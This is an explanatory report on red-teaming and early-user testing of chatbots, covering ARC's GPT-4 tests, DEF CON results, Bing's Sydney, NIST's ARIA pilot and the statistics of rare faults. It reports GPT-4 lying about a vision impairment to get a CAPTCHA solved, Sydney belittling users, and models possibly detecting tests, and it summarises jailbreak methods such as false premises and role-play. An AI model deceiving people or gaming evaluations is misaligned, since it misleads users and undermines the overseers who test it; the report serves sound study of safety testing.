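The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own to copy itself to new computers, gather money and avoid being shut down, and found that it could not. During one exercise, however, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

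ARC could not give GPT-4 further training for the task, which might have made the model more capable. It also never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that ARC would need to do its own training and test the final version before it could judge the released model reliably.

OpenAI used the experts' findings to collect more training examples of refusals, including for requests about dangerous chemicals. The technical report prints one such request from an expert, which an early version of GPT-4 answered and the launch version refused. GPT-4 responded to forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but this figure reflects all of OpenAI's safety work, not just the experts' testing. Users could still jailbreak the model, but several testers told Murgia that OpenAI had been rigorous. Those who worked on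 security noticed the answers becoming considerably safer over the months.

### The hackers at DEF CON

In August 2023, anyone attending DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, could try to break eight language models from leading companies. Three non-profit or community groups organised the event, called the Generative Red Team Challenge, with support from the White House. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, participants held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days and could choose from 21 challenges. The participants included 220 community college students.

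The organisers' transparency report came out in 2024. Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging, and ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives the success rates for several topics:

| What contestants tried to get | Successful submissions |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Different treatment of minority and majority groups through overcorrection | 40% |
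| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

These are not failure rates, because contestants chose which attempts to submit and were presumably more likely to submit those they thought had worked. The models also differed a lot, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete systems with extra protections. The published conversations do not identify which company's model was used.

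The best method was to start from a false premise. One contestant asked how Qatar being the largest producer of iron affected the world economy, and the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed all 580 times.

Accounts differ on how well role-play worked. ITPro Today reports that the chatbots mostly resisted requests to act as an evil twin or a kindly grandmother. The organisers' summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role-play and story-writing among the successful strategies. Perhaps companies had trained their models against well-known role-play scripts but not new ones.

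According to the summary, ordinary people also talk to chatbots in much the way that successful attackers did. They mention their opinions and personal circumstances, and may accidentally steer the chatbot towards what they want to hear. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the report's authors, concluded that companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming their users' mistakes. Security specialists working alone might well have missed this, because most would have been looking for the tricks.

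### Later and more specialised tests

Outside testing has since grown. OpenAI had about twice as many outside testers for GPT-4o as for GPT-4. Public contests have changed too. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the 2024 DEF CON challenge as "less flashy and more procedural". It aimed to simulate a realistic evaluation rather than collect individual prompts that made a model misbehave.

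Outside experts can also contribute without attacking the model. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, to design questions covering five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on these questions for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published that year. An AI model graded the answers, and OpenAI checked its grades against an expert's. Versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to comply with requests appeared able to bring together information on all five stages.

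OpenAI could then run the same questions on rival models. The comparison was not quite fair, because the gpt-oss models could browse the web and the Chinese models could not. But reusing questions in this way lets a small number of specialists contribute to many tests, as long as their questions remain relevant.

Developers still need testers who speak a wider range of languages. Microsoft's staff could not say whether a model's refusals would hold up in less common languages, and a 2026 contest in Singapore gives some reason for concern. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, reports that getting a chatbot to reveal a protected phrase in English took more than an hour and 58 techniques. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, the chatbot revealed it immediately when someone asked whether it knew any special words. IMDA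 suggests that the model did not connect "special words" with "protected information" in Khmer. This is only one example, but a red team working only in English would have missed it.

### How the instructions steer testers

Anthropic had given its crowd fairly open instructions to avoid limiting what they tried. In a November 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues tested how much the wording of such instructions matters. They had an AI model rewrite Anthropic's instructions and four other real sets to name different risks at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed named making ricin, a poison. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting sets and tried them on five models.

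Across all the risks, 18.3% of attacks succeeded with the broadest instructions, 16.1% with the middle level and 17.3% with the most detailed, so more detail did not consistently raise the success rate. On the largest model, the success rate for attacks involving physical harm fell from 13.9% to about 5% as the instructions became more specific. The model probably refused explicit requests, such as one about a deadly poison, but answered vaguer ones. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions worked best.

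Attacks also succeeded more often with short (18.0%) or long (19.2%) instructions than with medium-length ones (14.9%). They succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm (21.7%, against 14.4% without) and less often when they included definitions (15.1%, against 18.7% without). Changing the risk named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as changing the model under attack.

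A developer could therefore make a model look safer just by rewording the instructions, perhaps without meaning to. A count of successful attacks is hard to interpret without knowing the instructions, and Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish them, or at least describe them where the exact text would be dangerous.

The experiment has limits. The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so something else about those texts may explain the difference. A single AI model judged which attacks succeeded. The attackers were also AI models, which are sensitive to small changes in wording, and people might respond differently. The results held with a more advanced model as the attacker, but nobody has repeated the experiment with human testers on this scale.

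### Independence, secrecy and time

Outside testers are not fully independent of the developer, which selects them, often pays them and decides what they can see. Even unpaid testers can benefit, since early access can give them an advantage in research or business, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. Testers who hope to be invited back have a reason not to be too difficult.

Testing by employees alone would not solve this. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because it has conflicting interests, while outsiders might recommend it but usually cannot enforce it. They suggest combining the two and requiring companies to disclose what the testers recommended. Ahmad and colleagues partly agree, since they want people outside the company to set risk thresholds.

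Contact between employees and outside evaluators can cause conflict. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. According to the Associated Press, all three disputed OpenAI's account, and one, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, which Korbak considered part of the job.

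Critics also object to secrecy agreements, because if testers cannot speak freely, the public has to rely on whatever the developer chooses to publish. In a 2024 review of six red-teaming exercises, Feffer and colleagues found that only three had led to the publication of specific harmful answers, and none had come with a full account of the cost. Without cost figures, a university or charity cannot easily judge whether it could do similar work.

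Developers reasonably reply that publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers. Ganguli and colleagues faced this problem with their 38,961 attacks, which somebody could use to train a more harmful model. They removed possible personal information and then released the data, because they decided that the benefit to researchers justified it. They also admitted that most organisations have strong reasons not to share such findings, including embarrassment. But much of what critics want companies to reveal, such as how long testers had, which version they used and which risks nobody examined, would not teach anyone how to attack the system.

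Limited time is a harder problem. An expert with 10 hours to test GPT-4 could try only a small part of what the model could do. In crowd exercises, people typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to attack whatever was easiest to break, so more difficult risks might get no attention. Some expert campaigns have lasted six or seven months, but a long campaign does not guarantee that any one tester gets much time, or that anyone sees the final version.

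In September 2026 OpenAI offered outsiders access to models during training. This could give testers more time and let them report a fault while it is still fairly easy to fix. Early access would not solve ARC's problem, because a model can gain abilities between an early test and the launch. It is therefore most useful if testers can also examine the finished system.

### The strain on testers

Outside testers face the same disturbing material as Microsoft's staff. Majumdar and colleagues warn that reading it and thinking like an attacker can cause psychological harm and make people less productive. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups, who may be best at recognising abuse and most hurt by it.

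*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) measured this strain in 20 people from stereotyped groups. In 45-minute sessions, they made 82 attempts to get harmful behaviour from language models, and 52 succeeded. On a standard workload questionnaire, they averaged 8.4 for effort and 5.75 for frustration, compared with about 4 for physical demand. One participant asked to stop 10 minutes early.

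Anthropic's crowdworkers were more positive, saying in surveys and informal comments that they enjoyed the work and had few negative feelings about it. Anthropic had warned them about the content and let them pick topics they could tolerate. Reviewers could preview a harmful passage and skip the conversation, and they had a group chat with each other and the researchers. These measures probably helped, but the well-being survey for reviewers was optional, and anyone who hated the work could have left. People who test for stereotypes about their own group also have less freedom to avoid upsetting subjects, because the test is about those subjects.

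The usual remedies are mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Automation can reduce how much disturbing material people have to read, but someone still has to check the results. The researchers read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing the attacks in their 2026 study, even though AI had written all of them.

### Whether the exercise is for show

In a 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theatre", meaning measures that make people feel safe without protecting them much. They found little agreement about what red-teaming covers, who should do it or what should happen afterwards. All six exercises they examined, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and DEF CON, revealed problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release a model.

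They also surveyed 104 research papers and found that 69 dealt only with risks whose seriousness people dispute, such as offensive language. Only 19 concentrated on risks that almost everyone wants to prevent, such as leaks of private information. If companies have the same priorities, a long list of findings might include little about the worst dangers.

The charge is only partly fair. A developer can fix a fault and then release the model, as OpenAI did with dangerous chemistry in GPT-4, and that is often the best outcome. Six publicly reported exercises are also too few to establish what companies do in private. The same review concludes that in every case red-teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and it says companies should keep using red-teaming alongside other tests. OpenAI likewise says red-teaming is not a complete solution.

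The developer's response to the results matters most. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "performative" unless the organisation tracks each problem, decides how urgent it is, fixes it and checks the fix. GPT-4's testers saw at least some of this happen, because they could try later versions and see that the answers had improved. Outsiders reading about the six exercises often could not tell whether the company had dealt with the risks adequately, because it gave few details of the fixes.

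## Testing by early users

Early users mostly want help with an email or an answer to a question, so they can run into faults that an attacker would have no reason to look for. A developer learns from these faults only if it hears about them and recognises which are serious. Microsoft's trial of an early Bing chatbot in India suggests that meeting these two conditions is harder than it seems.

### What ordinary use reveals

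A red-teamer who asks for help with a weapon often knows within a few messages whether the attempt has worked, but someone chatting for fun may carry on for two hours. A chatbot bases each answer on the conversation so far, so its answers late in a long session depend partly on its own earlier mistakes and the user's mood.

Emotional reliance takes even longer to appear. A person may come to depend on a chatbot over weeks, so a tester who plays a lonely person for an afternoon can check the chatbot's answers but not whether a real user would become attached to it. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to consider how a system changes its users' behaviour, and they warn that some effects appear only in sustained real-world use.

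Other faults come from innocent requests that nobody thought to test, such as asking what time a film starts. The developer may also know little about a user's language or country. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe a 2024 exercise in which Singapore's government and a non-profit tested chatbots for bias across nine countries and languages. They argue that the usual lists of harms are too general to apply without knowing local norms.

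Professional testers often have little contact with the people who will use the product. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teams and the organisations they work in, found that this makes it harder for them to argue for fixing harms to users. At least one team had invited malicious users to join its tests.

Ordinary users can behave like attackers too. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 214 chatbots that 87 higher-education teachers built during a training course. The teachers released 36 of the chatbots, and students and staff had 902 conversations with them.

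The teachers' own tests had covered 91% of the ordinary ways people later used the chatbots. But users also tried to misuse 14 of the chatbots, for example by asking them to give the answer to an exercise or write an essay. The teachers had tested for only six of the 23 misuses, counting each kind once per chatbot.

Giving away answers made up 38% of the failures with real users, but only 4% of those in the teachers' tests. In 92% of these cases, the teachers had already told the chatbot not to give direct answers but hadn't tried to make it break that rule.

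Chatbots that their builders had tested more did not fail less often. Xiao and colleagues suggest that when teachers test, they naturally imitate the cooperative students they have in mind. A professional red team would probably have tried to make the chatbots reveal the answers, and the typical teacher had only three test conversations. Still, real users have motives, such as meeting a deadline, that the person who built the chatbot may not share.

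### Forms of early access

Companies use several names for early access, and they use them loosely.

| Form | Who gets the system | What the developer learns most easily | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private beta | A small invited group | Detailed complaints from people it can call back | People with no connection to the company |
| Trusted testers | People the company chooses for their knowledge or reliability | Careful reports and interviews | Careless or malicious use |
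| Waiting-list preview | Applicants, whom the company admits in batches | Ratings and logs in large numbers | People who would never apply |
| Early business customers | Firms that use the chatbot in their own work or products | Failures in a real job | Uses outside that job |

A business customer has a good reason to report faults, because its own customers will blame it for them. But a bank's assistant will get few questions about films or loneliness, so a good result there is weak evidence of how a general chatbot will behave.

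A developer can move from one form to another, as OpenAI did when it opened DALL·E 2 to a waiting list. The groups vary widely in size. OpenAI gave ChatGPT to about 50 testers before its release, while the waiting list for Bing Chat grew to more than a million people, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*.

### Ratings, complaints, logs and interviews

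Ratings are the easiest feedback to collect because a user only has to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But rare faults barely change the overall approval rate. If 100,000 people each hold one conversation and the chatbot threatens ten of them, its approval rate falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point, even if all ten give it a thumbs-down. Users may also approve of a fluent answer because they don't know it is wrong.

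A complaint can identify a serious fault, but the user has to recognise the fault, care enough to report it and find out where to send the report. If nobody complains, the chatbot may be working well, or people may have stopped using it.

Logs include the conversations of people who never complain, but the developer has to know what to search for. Logs also do not show what the user did next, and a user who stopped typing may have gotten an answer or given up. In the study of teachers' chatbots, users came in through anonymous links, so the researchers could not tell whether two conversations involved the same person. A developer with records like that could not spot someone who came back every night in distress.

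Interviews can show why a person trusted a bad answer or kept talking to the chatbot. But they take time, and the people who agree to one are probably more interested in the product than most users.

These signals are more useful together. For example, after a single complaint about insults, the developer can search the logs for more of them and calculate a failure rate. Microsoft received a complaint like this about its own chatbot more than two months before it launched Bing Chat.

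### Bing Chat, from India to the limit on chats

Microsoft began testing a Bing chat feature, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020. It disclosed this only after the 2023 launch (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). In a statement to Futurism, the company said the tests had begun "more than a year ago" and used earlier models. The chatbot apparently also ran in Indonesia.

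On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained about the chatbot Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. Mollman (2023) recounts the exchange in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*. Sydney became rude after Gupta compared it with a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you."

Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, although they closely resemble what other people saw later. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, Gupta also provoked the chatbot, growing more aggressive as the conversation went on and swearing at it.

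The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what Gupta was talking about and asked whether it was a Bing issue. Other users joined the thread. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*, one who had access from December to early January quoted the chatbot as saying "You are human, and I am bot". In an exchange dated 5 December, Sydney denied that Elon Musk owned Twitter and accused the user of spreading disinformation. Another user wrote that Microsoft should fix the bot completely or remove it.

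Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and began admitting people to a limited preview. Within a week, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing in Blackpool, England. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, because it was February 2023 and the release date was December 2022. It then insisted that the year was 2022, as Fortune (2023) reported, and told the user, "You have not been a good user".

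Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours. It wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it was in love with him. It also described his marriage as unhappy. Roose came away "deeply unsettled".

Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, its report on the preview's first week, in mid-February. People in more than 169 countries had used the preview, and 71% of the ratings for its AI-generated answers were positive. Microsoft gave no separate figure for chats, where the problems occurred. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or answer in a tone the company had not intended.

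Microsoft suggested two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would not run into it. But the argument about *Avatar* began with an innocent question about film times, so this explanation did not cover every case.

The report also said that people were using chat for "social entertainment", which Microsoft had not fully expected from a search engine. Developers can learn about such uses from early users. Someone who wants company has a reason to ask 15 questions, unlike someone looking up a train time.

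Microsoft then limited the length of chats (to five turns, according to Windows Central). When users asked about Sydney or its feelings, Bing now said that it preferred not to continue the conversation. The length limit also ended long chats that were going well, but it was quick to introduce and made the known problem much less likely.

Microsoft dropped the waiting list in May. It said that users had held more than half a billion chats in 90 days and would soon be able to return to earlier ones.

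### What happened to the warning

Microsoft argued that it could not have learned all this without the public. It wrote in its first-week report that building the product "can't be done solely in the lab", and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Scott's claim is too strong, since a tester could easily have held a two-hour conversation. More importantly, Microsoft had already gone outside the lab, and its users in India had reported the fault 11 weeks before the launch.

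The people in charge may never have seen the complaint. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that the team had missed some cases. The confused reply from customer service also suggests that nobody had told the forum's staff about the trial or where to send reports.

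The Decoder takes a harsher view and says Microsoft knew about the flaws but launched anyway to profit from the excitement over ChatGPT. Microsoft had a motive, since its chief executive, Satya Nadella, talked openly about making Google "dance". But The Decoder's evidence is the forum thread on Microsoft's website, and the people who chose the launch date may not have read it.

Microsoft's statements point to a third possibility, that the complaint concerned a different model and so might have revealed little about the one in the new Bing. This defence has become weaker since April 2026, when the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4, the model behind the new Bing, in India in 2022. Microsoft had denied this to the New York Times but confirmed it after the New Yorker's investigation appeared, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing,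 report claims*.

None of this proves that GPT-4 wrote the replies to Gupta, because the trial was long and used more than one model. But the chatbot behaved very similarly in the Musk and *Avatar* exchanges, relying on outdated information and then turning on the person who corrected it. Even if an older model wrote the replies to Gupta, Microsoft had reason after seeing them to test the new one for the same fault.

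The warning most likely never reached anyone who could act on it, but that does not fully excuse Microsoft. Parakhin's remark was about what users had reported. If Microsoft kept logs, it also had the chatbot's side of the conversations, and someone searching a year of them for insults might have found the problem without Gupta's help.

The trial also seems to have escaped review. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, with procedures dating from 2021. Microsoft says the board examined GPT-4 before release. The New Yorker reported that Microsoft went ahead in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* cites a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey that also says the board had not approved the test. People using a chatbot in a small trial are already exposed to its faults, though the company may regard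 the trial as a test that needs no approval.

### NIST's comparison of three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared ordinary use with attack more directly in a 2024 pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

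*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains how the applications' harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. A chatbot that had to discuss a television series without spoilers represented one that must not reveal, say, how to make a biological weapon. A meal planner represented systems that might work less well for some groups of people, and a travel planner represented systems that state falsehoods confidently.

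NIST tested each application in three ways:

- In model testing, usually a single engineer ran a short script. The meal planner's script had eight requests, including one for Fourth of July hamburgers for somebody with coeliac disease.
- In red-teaming, people tried to break the application's rules, for example by getting it to recommend a food that the user could not eat.
- In field testing, people planned a meal or trip of their own, or asked about a series they liked. They went on until they had what they needed, and then filled in a questionnaire.

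Anyone over 18 living in the United States, professional or not, could enrol as a red-teamer, and 457 people did, according to Kennedy and colleagues. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) presents results for three applications, drawing on the opinions of 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. Experts also annotated 196 sessions. NIST's full pilot report (2025) puts the number of annotated dialogues at 508, perhaps because it covers all seven applications.

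The scores below run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is unreliable or does not do its job.

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application did worst in a different kind of test. The applications had different tasks, so NIST warns against comparing them with each other, but the differences within each row are interesting.

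The television guide did worst with ordinary users. Their typical rating for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction was the midpoint of the scale, while they strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers. The guide plausibly avoided spoilers by telling people too little. NIST's red-teamers could also count it as a success if the guide withheld harmless information, but someone who just wants to know about a series is more likely to notice unhelpful answers.

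The meal planner did badly on the script, yet the field testers were fairly happy with it. Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations. The application may have struggled with isolated requests, or the script may have been unlike real use. Users may also have missed problems that the experts saw. This would matter most for someone with an allergy, who might be satisfied with a dangerous recipe.

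Some evidence supports that last explanation. In field tests of the meal planner, the experts' annotations gave a risk score of 3.56 and the users' answers gave 2.03. For the travel planner, the scores were 3.06 and 1.67. For the television guide, the users' score was higher, at 5.00 compared with 3.58 from the experts. The two groups answered different questions, which may explain part of each gap.

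The pilot was too small to support many firm conclusions, and NIST did not estimate the uncertainty in its scores. Experts gave all three applications almost the same score for superfluous information, about 7.4 in field testing and 4.7 in red-teaming. Three unrelated applications are unlikely to be so similar, so these scores may reflect the experts or the method more than the chatbots. The experts also found it hard to tell whether an application had broken its rules. They recorded 185 violations and 445 cases without one, but could not decide in another 111.

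The published scores are averages, so readers cannot tell from them which faults only the field testers found. Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media & Research that human testers can reveal effects "not known ahead of time" (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). To establish that, NIST would need to publish lists of the faults found by each kind of test and compare them.

The pilot also left out several things that make ordinary use valuable. All the tests were in English, and each application had to start every session from the same state, so nobody could build up a relationship with it over weeks. NIST planned a larger evaluation after the pilot, and in September 2026 it published a manual for running tests of this kind.

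### How early users differ from the public

People who join a waiting list for a chatbot are usually more enthusiastic about the technology than later users. Like a developer's own employees, many are probably also better at using it, so the developer may underestimate how often the product will confuse or mislead less experienced people.

Enthusiastic early users can also make some failures look more common than they will be after release. Microsoft thanked the users who had tested Bing's limits, chatted for two hours and written about it online. Most people who want a search result don't do any of these things. The failure rate in a preview may therefore be higher or lower than after release, depending on the fault. Hostile replies in long chats were probably more common among curious early users, while harm from believing a false answer may become more common later.

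Early users have usually also accepted some risk. They know the product is unfinished, and they can leave. After a public launch, the users include people who open a search engine or an office program and find a chatbot in it. Even a careful preview affects some people who never signed up, such as someone who receives an email the chatbot wrote. The users in India may not have had a choice either, because according to the New Yorker's investigation, they did not know they were testing GPT-4.

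## What a limited test can and cannot show

Even if early users perfectly resembled the public, there would be far fewer of them, and a small group can easily miss a rare fault. Two short formulas show how large this problem is in ordinary use. The formulas don't apply to attackers, who look for faults on purpose and can share what they find.

### The chance of seeing a rare fault

Suppose a fault has a failure rate of p. The chance that one conversation avoids the fault is 1 − p. The chance that n unrelated conversations all avoid it is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. Otherwise the testers see the fault at least once, so:

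Chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 testers hold 100 conversations each, they hold 10,000 in total. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the testers have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the public then holds 10 million conversations, the same fault will occur about 100 times.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the chance of seeing nothing for several sizes of test. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the chance of seeing the fault at least once:

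| Failure rate | 520 conversations | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.5% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40.6% | 87.8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.1% | 18.9% | 63.2% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

After a test with no faults, a developer will want to know how common the fault could still be. The usual method is to find the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n the answer is very close to:

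95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a test finds no faults in n conversations, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 3/n. (The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) With no faults in 10,000 conversations, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, which would still allow up to about 3,000 cases in 10 million public conversations. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't establish that.

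To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the 100 testers would each need to hold about 3,000 conversations. Few people would agree to that, which is one reason to widen access in steps.

### Why real tests reveal less

Both formulas assume that the test conversations are independent of each other and resemble the public's, and that somebody notices every fault. Real tests usually fall short on all three.

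A tester who likes cooking may ask 100 questions about cooking, which reveal less than 100 questions from different people. The standard correction is to divide n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1 in the example, the 10,000 conversations give about as much information as 900 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 3,000 cases in 10 million to about 33,000. With 1,000 testers holding 10 conversations each, it would be about 5,700. Kaur cautions that this use of the correction is only approximate, but a developer should clearly prefer more testers to more conversations per tester.

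Developers rarely publish enough for an outsider to make this correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of risky prompts, probably between 0.3% and 3.1%, but not the share of harmful answers, although answers are what users receive.

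Test conversations may also be unlike real ones. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test requests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is unsurprising, since most users aren't attacking the chatbot. The collections may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur could not check this because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist. To test ordinary use more realistically, a developer can replay past conversations.

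Finally, testers overlook faults, as some of NIST's field testers may have done with the meal planner. If they notice a fault only half the times it occurs, the upper bound doubles to 6/n.

### What a clean result is worth

Kaur shows that a test without failures can be useful evidence about common faults. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a fault affects 1 in 100 conversations or only 1 in 200. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. For a fault around 100 times rarer still, it is almost no evidence.

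A single failure has nearly the opposite pattern. When a fault is very rare, seeing it once almost doubles the odds that the higher of the two rates is correct. In a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is more informative than a single failure for faults more common than about 1 in 750, and less informative for rarer ones.

Kaur then examined eight widely used sets of test questions, with between 250 and 2,100 items each. Seven were large enough that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 100 would be unlikely to pass every item by luck, but none was large enough to rule out luck at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models takes even more data. To detect reliably that a new model has half the failure rate of an old one that fails 1 time in 100, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model, more than any of the eight sets contains.

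These calculations use assumed failure rates, because developers publish few real ones. Two of the sets also measure something other than harmful answers, such as needless refusals. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on this, since each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires about ten times as many prompts.

The number of prompts required also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially considers the two rates equally likely. A clean test would need 915 prompts for a fault that might occur 1 in 100 times, but about 92,000 for one that might occur 1 in 10,000 times. For very rare catastrophic failures, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

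### Attackers search instead of sampling

Ordinary users come across a fault by chance, so a failure rate is meaningful for them. Attackers change their approach after every refusal and keep whatever works. Once one succeeds, others can copy the method and may be able to trigger at will a fault that had occurred once in 100,000 conversations.

In 2026, a single jailbreak technique prompted US export controls affecting Anthropic's newest models. The models were back by July, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can reduce that chance by closing the accounts of people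 who make repeated attempts.

Counting attempts is therefore a poor way to measure a red team's work. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 attacks, each building on the last, has completed one trial, not 100. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning without knowing what the first person learned.

One such trial can still be very informative. If a campaign would break a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one only 10% of the time, a failed campaign raises the odds that the system is strong ninefold. A developer would need about 4,400 random prompts to get equally strong evidence about a fault that might occur once in 1,000 conversations. But if the campaign would also break 85% of strong systems, even five failed campaigns in a row would be weaker evidence than that single failure.

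These percentages are invented. A developer could measure the real ones by running the campaign against a model known to have the weakness and counting how often the testers find it. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. The measurement could mislead if the model under test detects that it is being tested and the model with the known weakness does not.

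### Anthropic's classifier trials

Anthropic ran two trials of constitutional classifiers, programs that check what users send to a chatbot and what it answers. It trains them on examples that an AI model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. People searched for the same kind of failure in both trials, first in a closed group and then in public.

The testers were trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is the failure to worry about because making a dangerous weapon takes many steps, and a person without training needs reliable, detailed help with most of them. A universal jailbreak would provide that help. Without one, an attacker who had a 60% chance of getting help with each of ten steps would have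 only a 0.6% chance of getting it with all ten, assuming the steps were independent.

The figures below come from Sharma and colleagues and from Anthropic's own announcement, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Closed bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | 405 people invited from 800 applicants | Anyone, for one week in February 2025 |
| People counted | 183 | 339 |
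| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and another on the borderline |

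Participants in the bounty submitted 113 reports. In nine of them, the model answered more than six questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report had answers to more than five. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but it succeeded because Anthropic had set up the system incorrectly. The classifier correctly flagged the harmful text, but some of it still reached the user, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

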